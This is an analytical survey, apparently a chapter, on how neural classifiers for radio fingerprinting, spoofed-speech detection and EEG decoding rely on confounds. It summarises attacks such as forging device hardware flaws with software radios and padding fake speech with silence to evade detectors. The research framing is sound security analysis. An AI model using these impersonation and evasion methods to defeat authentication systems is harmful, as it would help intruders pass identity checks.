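Another approach is to look for a flaw whose effects the channel cannot reproduce. A channel can strengthen or weaken the frequencies a transmitter sends but can't add new ones, whereas a non-linear amplifier can, an effect called spectral regrowth. For example, if the amplifier's output contains a small term proportional to the cube of its input, two tones at frequencies 20 and 24 produce additional tones at $2 \times 24 - 20 = 28$ and $2 \times 20 - 24 = 16$.

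In *Towards Robust RF Fingerprint Identification Using Spectral Regrowth and Carrier Frequency Offset*, Xie, Peng and Zhang (2024) measured spectral regrowth in WiFi preambles. WiFi divides its 20 MHz band into 64 narrow carriers, of which the first part of the preamble uses 12 and the second uses 52. The team took two segments from each part and gave the network the strengths of the unused carriers, 128 numbers in all.

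The channel still affects these numbers because it multiplies the regrowth along with the rest of the signal. The team argues that on the used carriers, the amplifier's filtering effect swamps its non-linear distortion. That filtering has the same mathematical form as the channel, so a network can easily confuse the two. The unused carriers have no intended signal for the filter to act on.

Most of the 128 numbers probably don't measure regrowth, though. The first part of the preamble repeats every 16 samples. If the amplifier distorts each repetition in the same way, its output also repeats every 16 samples, so it contains only every fourth carrier. Only four of the 52 unused carriers in the first part are among these. Regrowth can also appear on the 12 unused carriers in the second part. Each part has two segments, so regrowth can account for only 32 of the 128 numbers. The other 96 must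 come from noise, phase noise, leftover clock offset or an amplifier that is still settling. Some of these also differ between devices, so the network may have used them.

The team recorded ten commercial devices in an office in February 2024, then in another office and a corridor in July. They trained the network in one place while the devices moved around, and tested it in the other two. The receiver had four antennas, far enough apart to receive different echoes, and the system could average its predictions over them. It could also favour devices whose usual clock offset was close to the measured one. The table shows the average accuracy over 24 combinations of training and test recordings:

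| Input to the network | One antenna | Four antennas | Four antennas and clock offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused carriers (regrowth) | 68.61% | 82.32% | 92.76% |
| Used carriers | 52.62% | 65.10% | 82.75% |
| Equalised signal | 55.49% | 67.80% | 83.82% |
| Difference between the logarithmic spectra of neighbouring symbols | 51.00% | 68.14% | 80.11% |

The last row is the WiFi counterpart of dividing neighbouring columns, because subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing. Regrowth did better than the other inputs in all three columns. Many of the tests spanned five months, much longer than in most of the experiments described so far. But the ten devices included eight different models, so much of the task was telling models apart, and the team used only one receiver.

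The system also owes about ten percentage points of its accuracy to the clock offset, which an attacker can set in software. The team multiplies the network's score for device $k$ by

$$w_k = \frac{1}{|f - \bar{f}_k|}$$

where $f$ is the measured offset and $\bar{f}_k$ is the device's average offset in training. Suppose an outsider transmits with an offset 10 Hz from device 1's average and 10,000 Hz from device 2's, and the network gives device 1 a share of 1% and device 2 a share of 99%. The weighted scores are $0.01/10 = 0.001$ and $0.99/10{,}000 = 0.000099$, so the system chooses device 1 by a factor of ten. In this case, the system ignores the hardware evidence because the offset is a good match. Xie, Peng and Zhang tested only the ten known devices, so their results do not include such an attack.

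Yang, Camtepe and colleagues (2024) isolate the amplifier in another way in *Robustness and Security Enhancement of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification in Time-Varying Channels*. Each LoRa device sends one packet at high power and the next at low power, and the receiver divides the spectrum of the first preamble by that of the second. This cancels the channel, any fixed filter and the chirps, which are the same in both preambles, and leaves the change in the amplifier's behaviour between the two power levels.

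However, an ideal chirp has constant amplitude, so a simple amplifier without memory multiplies the whole preamble by one factor at high power and by another at low power. The quotient is then nearly the same number at every frequency. That number is the size of the device's power step, which another transmitter might match just by adjusting its output power. Real amplifiers and chirps are not ideal, so the quotient may contain more information, but the experiment does not show how much.

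The method also needs more cooperation than the others. The devices have to alternate their power, the receiver must discard pairs of packets if the channel changed too much between them, and the operator has to retrain the network on recordings from the site. With 200 such recordings per device, accuracy on 20 devices of the same design was 99.4% indoors and 98.2% outdoors. The retraining and test packets came from the same hour of recording for each device in each environment, so the results do not show how the system would perform on another day or with another receiver.

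### Swapping the background between devices

Instead of working out in advance which parts of a signal come from the channel, an engineer can train a network to separate them. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for RF Fingerprint Extraction under Unknown Channel Statistics*, use three networks for this:

- The extractor turns a preamble into a fingerprint, a short list of numbers.
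- The background network produces a version of the preamble that stays as close as possible to the original but from which the extractor can no longer identify the device.
- The generator combines a fingerprint with a background to make a complete signal.

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the extractor stays fixed while the other two networks learn to take signals apart and put them back together. In the second, the generator combines the fingerprint of device A with a background from device B. The extractor has to identify the result as device A, so it learns to ignore the background. This amounts to augmentation with channels taken from the training data instead of a simulation. Xie, Xu and colleagues prefer this because a simulated channel may differ from real ones, and training on it may lead the network to ignore useful features or rely on fragile ones.

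The team trained the networks on recordings in which the direct path dominated, then tested them in places with strong echoes. They report that their method generalised better than conventional ones, including to devices absent from training.

The networks treat anything that reveals the device's label as part of the fingerprint, which limits what they can separate. In the two-feature example from the WiFi section, the channel feature averages +1 for A and −1 for B. A background that doesn't reveal the device can't contain this difference, so the difference must go into the fingerprint. When the generator puts A's fingerprint on B's background, the new signal still has A's channel, and the extractor can still use it. The method can therefore swap only channel variation that the training data doesn't tie to one device. Xie, Xu and colleagues rely on small differences in the angle and position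 of the antennas between recordings. An engineer who never moves the devices might not have enough of this variation, and would have to record each device in several places.

### Removing the receiver as well

A network may still depend on the receiver after an engineer reduces the effects of echoes. *Towards Receiver-Agnostic and Collaborative Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2022) combines the channel-independent spectrogram with adversarial training. A second output of the network is trained to identify the receiver, while the training algorithm changes the shared features to make that harder, aiming to leave features that identify only the transmitter.

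Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, use ordinary spectrograms in a logarithmic scale. At a high signal-to-noise ratio, the contributions of receiver, channel and transmitter then simply add up:

$$\log|Y| \approx \log|R| + \log|H| + \log|T|$$

The team records every device with two receivers, adds a different simulated channel to each recording, and trains the network on pairs of recordings from the same device. The loss combines the usual penalty for misidentifying a device with a term that rewards similar features for the two recordings in a pair and different features for recordings outside it. Within a pair, $R$ and $H$ differ and $T$ is the same, so the network achieves the lowest loss by using $T$.

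This method keeps the transmitter's filter, which division deletes in advance, so the network can learn the filter if it looks the same through many different channels. This may be why ordinary spectrograms did better than channel-independent ones in the team's tests, even when both networks trained on pairs. Ma and colleagues suggest that the division may weaken hardware features.

For the most demanding test, they trained on stationary devices one metre from two receivers. Someone then walked around with the devices while six receivers recorded them, including five that were not used in training. Accuracy on the ten devices was above 85% for every receiver, with and without a direct path. Networks that used raw IQ samples gave unstable results, although they did better than networks that used spectrograms at a few fixed positions in another test.

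This method requires a second receiver and labelled recordings from both receivers. Pretraining the network on public recordings of other devices reduces the amount of data needed. In one test, pretraining raised accuracy from 25.9% to 77.2% with 20 packets per device, but made almost no difference with 200.

Pairing also can't remove a confound that both recordings share. If a device was warm or in a particular software state in all its training recordings, both receivers recorded that condition, and the network can learn to identify the device by it. The team varied places and receivers but did not systematically compare days, and tested only known devices.

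*Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* describes a way to replace a receiver without retraining the classifier. The system removes the channel by dividing the spectrum by a slightly shifted copy of itself, which works because echoes usually affect neighbouring frequencies in much the same way. The old and new receivers both record a single transmitter, and a small network learns to convert the new receiver's signals into those the old one would have recorded. In a simulation with twelve WiFi transmitters and three receivers, the system was more than 90% accurate at a signal-to-noise ratio of 24 decibels. The old receiver must still work when the new one arrives, which it may not if the operator is replacing it because of a fault.

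### Preprocessing as a defence against outsiders

Some of these teams did test outsiders. The 2021 LoRa study enrolled ten devices and used five others of the same model as intruders. All LoRa devices send the same preamble, so the test resembles Eve's naive impersonation with the repeated frame. The system rejects a packet if its features are too far from those of the enrolled devices. Given one packet from an enrolled device and one from an intruder, it ranked the intruder's as more suspicious with probability 0.9905. But the team recorded the enrolment, legitimate and intruder packets in the same room, so the test doesn't show whether the system could still reject intruders if the location changed after enrolment.

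*SecureRF-Net* (Badini, Quiroga Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) used channel-independent spectrograms to recognise six radios of the same model from the public ORACLE recordings. Accuracy was 94% when training and test data came from the same distance, and about 83% at distances the network had not trained on. With a softmax threshold of 0.92, the system rejected more than 97% of signals from unfamiliar radios. In the 2025 attack, a threshold of 0.95 rejected at most about a fifth of Eve's signals, but the two studies used different radios, signals, networks and training methods. Badini and colleagues did not repeat their test with raw samples, so the higher rejection rate can't be attributed to the spectrogram. They also describe recognition of legitimate devices as high but don't report how many the threshold rejected.

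Yang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. Five rogue devices of the same design as the legitimate ones claimed each legitimate device's identity in turn. Indoors, the probability of ranking a rogue packet as more suspicious than a legitimate one was 0.939 with ordinary spectrograms and 0.992 with the power quotient and the retrained network. Outdoors, it rose from 0.918 to 0.993. These gains reflect the retraining as well as the preprocessing. The legitimate test packets also came from the same hour of recording as the retraining packets, but the network had never trained on the rogues' recordings. It could therefore have rejected some rogues because their sessions were unfamiliar. When a rogue contributed packets during enrolment, the system no longer detected it reliably. No preprocessing can prevent that, because the network learns the rogue's hardware under a legitimate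 device's name.

These results make preprocessing look promising, but they do not show that it is required. Cao and colleagues argue that ordinary networks are poorly suited to extracting hardware flaws from raw signals because they learn roughly linear or piecewise linear functions. Cekic and colleagues provide a partial counterexample using a simulated WiFi fleet, in which a network trained on sufficiently varied data learned hardware flaws from offset-corrected waveforms that still contained the echoes. However, they tested accuracy on known devices, so their result is little evidence of how the network would handle unknown devices.

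Removing the channel is also not enough to keep outsiders out. If preprocessing completely removes the channel feature $c$ in the two-feature example, the best classifier for devices A and B is $L = 20s$. The stranger from the previous section, whose hardware feature averages −0.3, then has average log-odds of −6, which corresponds to 99.8% confidence in B. If the stranger's packets vary as much as A's, a confidence threshold of 0.95 accepts 94% of them but only about 32% of A's own packets. The softmax confidence in B is high because the stranger's hardware feature is more extreme than that of either device.

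With the channel removed, however, a rule based on distance can work. The average of $s$ over 25 independent packets has a standard deviation of 0.02, so the stranger is ten standard deviations from B. Unlike the average of the old log-odds, this average isn't affected by small changes in the channel, but the hardware has to stay stable.

Preprocessing can also discard evidence against an attacker. For example, an operator might want to know if a stationary sensor's signal suddenly arrives with the echoes of another room, but a system that removes the channel would need a separate check to detect this.

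It is also unclear how much channel removal would have helped against Eve. The network was responding partly to her waveform, and a known waveform is easy to send whether or not the receiver removes the channel. A team could test this by giving the same recordings of Eve to two networks, one with preprocessing and one without, and comparing how many of her signals each accepts when both accept 95% of legitimate ones.

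## Forging the hardware traits themselves

If preprocessing removes the channel completely and the network recognises transmitters only by their hardware, an outsider gains nothing by sending a familiar frame from a familiar place. But they can still measure a legitimate transmitter's hardware flaws and use a software-defined radio to add the same flaws to their own signal.

### Imitation by software radio in 2009 and 2010

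The first demonstrations of such forgery are older than most neural networks for fingerprinting. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating the Security of Physical-Layer Identification Systems* (Gerdes, Mina and Daniels, 2012) describes two attacks on a method that identified WiFi cards by errors in their modulation. In 2009, Edman and Yener generated signals with the measured features of a legitimate laptop, and the system accepted 75% of them, compared with 55% of replayed recordings. In 2010, Danev and colleagues succeeded 98% of the time with generated features. Their task was easier because the legitimate devices were software-defined radios like the attacker's, and because they took the features from the identification system's own measurements.

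Danev and colleagues also attacked a method that identified wireless sensors from the start of each transmission. The system accepted replayed signals sent over a cable, but it accepted those sent over the air only when the attacker took the genuine sensor's position. Here, the system's dependence on the channel made forgery harder.

### Eight numbers for a Bluetooth device

In July 2026, Albousayri and Hamdaoui described a more general forgery and tested it on 31 Bluetooth boards of the same model. The victim and the attacker each used a separate software-defined radio as a receiver. The team trained the victim's network on recordings made over a cable, so it could not use echoes to tell the boards apart.

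The attack describes each board by eight numbers. Six are the clock offset, a constant phase offset, the gain and phase mismatches between I and Q, and a DC offset in each branch. The other two are errors in Bluetooth's modulation. Bluetooth sends each bit by shifting the frequency slightly up or down, and a filter smooths the shifts. One number is the error in the size of the shift, and the other is the error in the smoothing.

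A neural network estimates these numbers from a captured signal. A fixed formula then rebuilds the signal from the numbers and the decoded bits. Training adjusts the network to bring the rebuilt signal as close as possible to the captured one, so nobody has to know the true size of a board's flaws beforehand. The attacker can use the estimates to apply a board's flaws to any message, whereas a replay can only repeat an old one. In a second version of the attack, the attacker also trains a substitute for the victim's classifier and uses it to make small corrections to the forged signal.

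Albousayri and Hamdaoui consider three levels of access. With full access, the attacker has both the victim's receiver and its classifier. With limited access, they have only the receiver, and with no access, they have to use a receiver of their own. The table shows how often the network identified a signal as the board the attacker was aiming for, out of 12 boards:

| Method | Full access | Limited access | No access |
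|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Small calculated change to a signal | Slightly better than guessing | Slightly better than guessing | Slightly better than guessing |
| Larger calculated change | About 63% | Much lower | Much lower |
| 2025 collusion attack (described below) | High | Low | Low |
| Estimated flaws, either version | Over 97% | Over 97% | Over 97% |

The larger calculated change also corrupted 14.63% of the message's bits. If the errors were independent, a message of 100 bits would arrive intact less than once in a million attempts, so the attacker might pass the identity check but could not communicate.

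The "no access" attack still requires recordings of the target, and its second version also requires labelled recordings of the other boards. In tests of different recording conditions, the attacker recorded three of the four sets over a cable, which would normally require having the boards, and the fourth over the air from two metres away.

With all 31 boards enrolled, the success rate without access fell to between 39.6% and 50.3%, compared with 3.2% for guessing. Some boards have nearly the same flaws, so the network can mistake a forgery of one for another. An operator can't count on this similarity as protection, because it also makes legitimate boards harder to tell apart.

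### What the network had learned

The forgeries also provide better evidence about the network than the 2025 laboratory attack did. When the attacker switches targets, the eight numbers are the main thing that changes, and the network's output changes with them. So the network must respond to these numbers or to something closely tied to them.

The attack also did not depend on a particular part of the message. In one test, the attacker estimated the hardware flaws from the first half of each recorded segment, while the victim's network used only the second half. The success rate dropped by an average of 8.5% to 13.7%, depending on the setting, but remained high.

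The team doesn't report how much each number contributes, but the clock offset was probably important. Transmitting a forgery shifted it by about 870 Hz and had little effect on the other numbers. That shift is only 0.36 parts per million at Bluetooth's frequency, or about 11 degrees of rotation over the 220 samples the network receives, yet correcting the transmission errors raised the success rate by up to 20%. If the network relied mostly on the clock offset, the attack copied a trait that Cekic and colleagues would have excluded from the fingerprint.

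The eight numbers do not include amplifier non-linearity. Bluetooth's signal has a nearly constant amplitude, so a simple amplifier distorts it very little. WiFi signals have high peaks, and forging them well might also require a model of the amplifier.

### Forgeries sent through the air

The results in the table come from direct injection, so the forged samples never passed through the attacker's transmitter, the air or the victim's receiver. Albousayri and Hamdaoui also sent forgeries over a cable and through the air, from 1.5 metres away with and without a metal sheet in the direct path, and from seven metres away in a room with many echoes. They transmitted on a frequency that neither side had used in training.

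The success rate fell as the signal became noisier. At seven metres, the signal was 9 to 13 decibels above the noise, compared with about 38 over the cable. After the team corrected for the transmission errors, success rates came close to those for direct injection. The paper doesn't say which receiver the team used to measure these errors, so it is unclear how an attacker without access to the victim's receiver would measure them.

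The design of the victim's network made little difference to the attack, which worked on five convolutional networks and a transformer, and somewhat less well on a recurrent network.

The form of the input mattered more. Forgery was easiest against victim networks that used raw samples or a combination of magnitude, phase and spectrum, and hardest against those that used the phase derivative, the change in the signal's angle from one sample to the next. The phase derivative also gave the best recognition of legitimate boards when the location or frequency changed. The attacker's substitute network used raw samples, so its corrections may have suited victims that did the same. But networks using the phase derivative were also the hardest to fool in over-the-air tests that included forgeries without those corrections. This may be because the phase derivative shows the shape of every frequency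 shift directly, while the forgery describes that shape with only two numbers.

### How channel removal can help a forger

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* that features designed to resist channel effects can make forgery easier. In their scenario, the attacker's accomplice has a receiver that uses the same features and classifier as the victim's. The accomplice compares forged signals with genuine ones and reports the difference, and the attacker adjusts the forgeries until they match.

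Because the accomplice is in a different place from the victim's receiver, the reports are useful only if a signal has the same features in both places. Raw samples differ between the two, and forgeries trained on them produced almost random identifications. With channel-resistant features, Xu and colleagues report success rates above 95% in most conditions. The 2010 sensor attack is consistent with this, since the channel also limited that forger.

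The collusion results come entirely from simulation. The ten legitimate transmitters and the attacker differed only in I/Q imbalance, so the attacker had to match just two hardware traits, fewer than a real transmitter has.

The features are also less resistant to the channel than the paper's derivation suggests. They consist of the signal's logarithmic power spectrum with its average subtracted. If the transmitted spectrum is $X(f)$ and the channel is $H(f)$, the result is

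$$2\left(\log|X(f)| - \overline{\log|X|}\right) + 2\left(\log|H(f)| - \overline{\log|H|}\right)$$

where the bars denote averages over all frequencies. The second term vanishes only if the channel affects all frequencies equally. If echoes weaken one part of the band, the dip remains in the features, but the derivation leaves this term out.

This may explain why the attack's success rate varied so much. Without a direct path between transmitter and receiver, the attack succeeded 97.40% of the time in one simulated office, 0.20% in another, and 12.40% in a simulation of a vehicle's surroundings. The paper doesn't report how well the classifier recognised legitimate devices in these conditions, and if it failed to recognise them too, the low rates are not evidence of security.

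When Albousayri and Hamdaoui tried this attack on their Bluetooth boards, it worked only with full access to the classifier. This seriously limits the attack in practice but doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because the original attack assumes that the accomplice knows the victim's classifier.

### Fooling the classifier without copying a device

An attacker may not need to copy a device's traits if the system's method of comparing signals is weak. Gerdes and colleagues give the example of a system that adds up the differences between a signal's features and the stored ones. If the stored features are 1, 2 and 3 and the attacker sends 3, 2 and 1, the differences are −2, 0 and 2, which add up to zero, so the system accepts a signal that doesn't resemble the device's. In 2012, they knew of no real attack of this kind on a fingerprinting system.

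The equivalent for neural networks is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that is calculated to change the network's output. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such perturbations on networks that recognised ten LoRa devices from channel-independent spectrograms. When the attacker had full knowledge of one network, a perturbation with a thousandth of the input's power reduced that network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%.

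Making the network identify packets as coming from a particular device took more power. A perturbation with about 0.3% of the input's power worked on 71.6% of packets, but reaching 98.9% required about 32% of the input's power.

Ma and colleagues also calculated a single perturbation for all packets, using different devices and a different type of network from the victim's. It caused the victim's network to mislabel 81.7% of packets, even with realistic timing delays. This would disrupt the system, but it isn't impersonation, because the attacker doesn't choose the label. At high power, the network identified every packet as the same device. The error rate levelled off at 90% because one packet in ten really came from that device.

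None of these perturbations went through the air. The team added them to the finished spectrogram, after the preprocessing had divided neighbouring columns. A transmitted perturbation would enter before the division, where its effect is different:

$$\frac{X_2 + V_2}{X_1 + V_1} \ne \frac{X_2}{X_1} + \frac{V_2}{V_1}$$

For example, if the signal's values are 2 and 3 and the perturbation adds 0.1 to each, their ratio changes from 1.5 to about 1.48. Adding the perturbation's own ratio, which is 1, after the division would give 2.5. The experiments therefore show that the networks are sensitive to such changes, but not that a transmitter could produce them.

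### Confounds and copied traits

A system can accept an outsider because it relies on a confound or because the outsider has copied the intended trait. These failures need different remedies. Better features can fix the reliance on a confound. In the two-feature example, removing the channel feature made it possible to reject the stranger near A's position.

Suppose a forger exactly reproduces the distribution of A's hardware feature $s$, which averages 0.1. The total variation distance between the legitimate and forged distributions of $s$ is then zero, so any rule based only on $s$ accepts both kinds of packet equally often. Removing confounds more thoroughly doesn't change this.

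Real copies are inexact, so better measurements can still help detect them. Suppose the forger's packets average 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per packet. Averaging 25 packets puts the forger only one standard deviation from A, and a rule that accepts A 95% of the time must accept the forger at least 74% of the time. With 400 packets, the gap is four standard deviations, enough to detect the forgery. But A's own feature would also have to stay constant to within a few thousandths, and the experiments with restarts and temperature give little reason to expect that.

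Another option is to measure traits that the forger hasn't copied, or to look for signs of the forger's own transmitter. Albousayri and Hamdaoui did not test this, because their victim was a closed-set classifier. Smailes and colleagues tested it on satellite signals by training one network to disguise replayed messages and another to detect them. At the threshold where the detector missed replays and raised false alarms at the same rate, that rate was only 0.4%, even after the team swapped the radios used for the replay. However, all the replayed messages and none of the genuine ones had passed through the team's channel emulator, so the detector may partly have recognised the test equipment.

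Some systems also update their stored references to follow slow changes in a device. Smailes and colleagues calculated sequences of signals that each shifted the reference slightly until it matched the attacker's transmitter, so the attacker no longer had to imitate the original device. They did not transmit these signals, and they assumed that the attacker knew the fingerprinting network and had some way to insert them.

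### What forgery costs

Supporters of fingerprinting can reply that it was meant to supplement cryptography, so it doesn't have to be impossible to forge. An attacker would need the device's key to produce a valid cryptographic signature, and would also have to copy the device's flaws to forge its fingerprint. How much the fingerprint adds to security depends on how hard it is to forge.

Smailes and colleagues note that a $440 software-defined radio can match the sampling rate of the satellite fingerprinting system they attacked, although the attacker also needs an antenna and an amplifier. They excluded high-end waveform generators, which can copy a signal almost perfectly, because these are too expensive for many attackers.

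Gerdes and colleagues calculated that a waveform generator could defeat one system for identifying wired devices even if the generator's sampling rate and resolution were much lower than those of the system's receiver. An operator therefore can't assume that an expensive receiver will keep out an attacker with cheaper equipment. However, the calculation ignored the channel, and this omission favours the attacker.

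Forging hardware traits with cheap equipment doesn't always work. The satellite experiment measured the fingerprinting system's equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system rejects genuine messages as often as it accepts replays. A rate of 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. Over a simulated rural channel, disguising the replays raised the rate from 26.4% for simple replays to 39.8%. Over a dense urban channel, the rate rose only from 26.4% to 26.5%.

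Once an attacker has a trained estimator, each additional target takes little computing time. The Bluetooth estimator needs at most 0.06% of the computing time of an older method that fits the same eight numbers step by step. The attacker still has to get close enough for a clean recording and a strong transmission. These studies don't measure the skill and working time an attack requires, which may cost more than the radio.

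The reply works best for networks that already use cryptography. ADS-B, AIS and many older satellites don't, so for them a fingerprint may be the main evidence of who is transmitting. Smailes and colleagues recommend combining fingerprinting with other countermeasures. An operator could check a ship's or aircraft's reported position against radar, which a forger can't change by copying a transmitter's flaws.

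## Voice and brain recordings: the same error outside radio

Networks that detect fake speech or interpret brain signals can fail in the same way as those that identify radios. The confound in the speech recordings was the length of the silence before and after the words, which an attacker can change with any audio editor. The confound in the brain recordings was a slow drift in the measured voltage, and it is much less clear whether an attacker could use that drift.

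### Telling genuine speech from fake

A speaker verification system checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. Synthetic speech can fool it. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) describes a test in which fake speech raised such a system's equal error rate from 2.30% to 36.00% for male voices. Engineers therefore add a separate detector that checks only whether the speech is genuine.

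Researchers usually test these detectors on data from the ASVspoof challenges. The 2015 challenge dealt with artificial speech and the 2017 challenge with replayed recordings (*t-DCF*, 2018). Part of the 2019 dataset contains fakes from text-to-speech programs and from voice-conversion programs, which make one person's speech sound like another's. The training fakes come from six programs and the final test adds 13 others, so a detector can't do well just by recognising the six it trained on.

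The usual measure is again the equal error rate, which is the detector's error rate when its threshold is set so that it rejects the same percentage of genuine recordings as it accepts of fake ones.

### What the silence gave away

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that the genuine recordings in the 2019 dataset had much longer silences at the start and end than many of the fakes. Engineers usually design text-to-speech programs to produce speech without surrounding silence, and they trim the silence from the training recordings.

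To measure how well silence alone identifies fakes, the team trained a small network whose only input was the length of the silence before the speech. Its equal error rate on the final test was 15.12%, so it was right about 85% of the time without any information about the voice. On the development data, whose fakes come from the same six programs as the training fakes, the rate was 31.09%. Silence was therefore a better clue to most of the unfamiliar programs in the final test than to the familiar ones, so testing on unfamiliar programs did not expose the shortcut.

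The team then trained larger networks with and without the silence. Three of them received a kind of spectrogram, and RawNet2 received the raw waveform, at 16,000 samples a second. The table shows their equal error rates on the final test:

| Network | Trained with silence | Trained on trimmed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 5.87% | 27.23% |
| Convolutional network with recurrent layers | 7.48% | 26.27% |
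| Recurrent network | 8.33% | 27.28% |
| RawNet2 (raw waveform) | 3.61% | 15.50% |

Without the silence, the three spectrogram networks did worse than the small network that was given only the length of the silence. After trimming, the convolutional network's error rate was still only 0.68% on the development data, but it was 26.27% on the final test. The network had apparently learned to recognise the six programs it was trained on, while the silence had helped it with new ones.

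In another test, the team trained a recurrent network on untrimmed recordings and trimmed only the test recordings. Its error rate rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. Some of this increase may have occurred because the training data contained little speech without silence. That explanation doesn't apply to the spectrogram networks in the table, which the team trained and tested on recordings trimmed in the same way.

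Silence can also contain legitimate evidence. Müller and colleagues point out that it includes faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a text-to-speech program may not imitate well. Trimming removes these too, so the table probably overstates how much the networks relied on length alone.

Researchers had found similar flaws in the ASVspoof 2017 dataset. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 case study by Chettri, Benetos and Sturm as among the first to document them. The fakes are replayed recordings, each made with a particular loudspeaker and microphone in a particular room. *A Study On Convolutional Neural Network Based End-To-End Replay Anti-Spoofing* (2018) notes that one such combination seems to appear in both the training and the development data, so a detector could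 recognise the equipment instead of the replay. The organisers later released a corrected version of the dataset, and it is still in use. *Robust Spoofed Speech Detection via Temporal Pyramid Modeling* (2026) uses ASVspoof 2017 as its main benchmark for replay attacks.

### Adding silence to the fakes

A drop in accuracy after trimming shows that a detector used the silence, but an attacker cares more about whether adding silence gets a fake accepted. Rubio and colleagues tested this on a modern detector built on XLS-R, a large speech model. They added four seconds of silence or noise to the test recordings, and in one version of the test they added it only to the fakes. This doesn't change the traces that the synthesis program left in the speech, so a detector that relied only on those traces should classify the recordings as before.

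The team compared two ways of training. One only added artificial distortions to the training recordings. The other also trimmed the silence from some of them, and added echoes, background noise and telephone compression. Rubio and colleagues report the relative increase in a detection cost, which combines both kinds of error. Multiplying out their figures for the 2019 test data gives these approximate costs:

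| Training | Unaltered test | Silence before the fakes | Silence after the fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion only, 2019 data | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Distortion only, 2019 data and ASVspoof 5 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| With trimming, 2019 data | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| With trimming, 2019 data and ASVspoof 5 | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Adding silence before the fakes multiplied the first detector's cost by about 65. An attacker can do this without access to the detector or a better synthesis program. Silence is therefore a confound that an attacker can control, as Eve could control which frame she sent.

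Adding silence to the end of the fake recordings is a cleaner test than adding it to the start. The detector analyses only about 4.04 seconds of each recording. If the team added the silence before cutting the recordings to that length, four seconds at the start would leave even a perfect detector only 0.04 seconds of speech to analyse. Silence at the end leaves the speech in place, and it still multiplied the first detector's detection cost by about 45.

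Rubio and colleagues conclude that trimming during training frees a detector from the shortcut but makes it considerably less accurate. The absolute costs suggest that this loss of accuracy may be too large. The detector trained on both datasets with distortion alone had a lower cost under attack than either detector trained with trimming had on unaltered recordings. Trimming also did not remove the dependence entirely, since the cost of the last detector in the table nearly doubled when the team added silence before both genuine and fake recordings. The training methods differed in several other ways too, so the loss of accuracy may not come from trimming.

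The newest dataset, ASVspoof 5, only partly solves the problem. Its organisers trimmed the silence and evened out the loudness in the test data, but the training data still contain the old differences. Rubio and colleagues report that adding these training data to the 2019 set made silence a better predictor of the label, although, judging by the table, the attack seems to have become less effective. They tested their attacks only on the 2019 and 2021 test data, so the attacks' effectiveness on ASVspoof 5 is unknown.

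Silence before the fakes raised the first detector's cost by 0.17 on the 2021 data and by about 0.25 on the 2019 data. The relative increases, 57% and more than 6,000%, can mislead because the cost started at 0.302 on the 2021 data and much lower on the 2019 data.

These datasets have confounds other than silence. A text-to-speech program often has a characteristic voice, and *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) reports that detectors may learn to recognise this voice instead of signs of synthesis. An attacker could evade such a detector by using a different voice. Sahidullah and colleagues examined shortcuts in voice biometrics more broadly in 2025, treating the classifier as a black box. Rubio and colleagues object that such methods have no formal way to tell a shortcut from an ordinary change in recording conditions.

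### Pictures in the brain, or time in the recording?

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages at electrodes on the scalp. In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a network could use half a second of EEG to tell which of 40 categories of picture a person was looking at. It was 82.9% accurate, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The best earlier result they cited was 29%, with at most 12 categories.

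Six people had viewed 50 pictures from each category in a block design, in which each person saw all 50 pictures of one category in a row, for half a second each, and then a blank screen for ten seconds. The team then randomly assigned 80% of the pictures to training, so each test recording came from the same 25 seconds as about 40 training recordings with the same label. Each category had its own block, like the radios that had only one session each.

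This matters because EEG voltages drift. Suppose the voltage at each electrode wanders at random, so that two measurements taken $t$ seconds apart typically differ by $\sqrt{t}$ microvolts. A test recording and its neighbour in the same block start half a second apart and differ by about 0.7 microvolts. The nearest recording from another block is at least ten seconds away and differs by about 3.2 microvolts or more. At a single electrode, the recording from the other block can still be the closer match by chance. Over 100 electrodes that drift independently, however, the squared differences add up to about 50 for the neighbour and at least 1,000 for the recording from the other block. A program that looks for the most similar training recording would then almost always find one from the same block, even if the brain had not responded to the picture.

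Li, Johansen and colleagues, in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2021), argued that this was how the network had succeeded. Their 2018 preprint, *Training on the test set?*, describes new recordings from one person, who saw the same 2,000 pictures once in blocks and once in random order. For the random order, the team also tried a false set of labels, giving every recording the number of its block whatever picture was on the screen. The table shows the accuracy of two classifiers, with and without a filter that removes slow changes in voltage:

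| Order and labels | Linear classifier, unfiltered | Convolutional network, unfiltered | Linear classifier, filtered | Convolutional network, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, true categories | 100% | 85.9% | 4.5% | 60.5% |
| Random order, true categories | 2.7% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Random order, block numbers | 100% | 95.4% | 2.7% | 47.7% |

When the pictures were shown in random order, neither classifier could identify their category. That result alone could mean that random order makes the brain's response harder to detect. The third row is stronger evidence, because both classifiers identified the block numbers almost perfectly in unfiltered data, even though those numbers have nothing to do with the pictures. Filtering prevented the linear classifier from doing this, but not the convolutional network.

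Tests on the original data support the same conclusion. The original network was still 92.9% accurate when given a single sample from a random moment while the picture was on the screen, so it hardly needed to follow the brain's response over time. Removing frequencies below 5 to 14 cycles a second reduced its accuracy from about 93% to about 30%.

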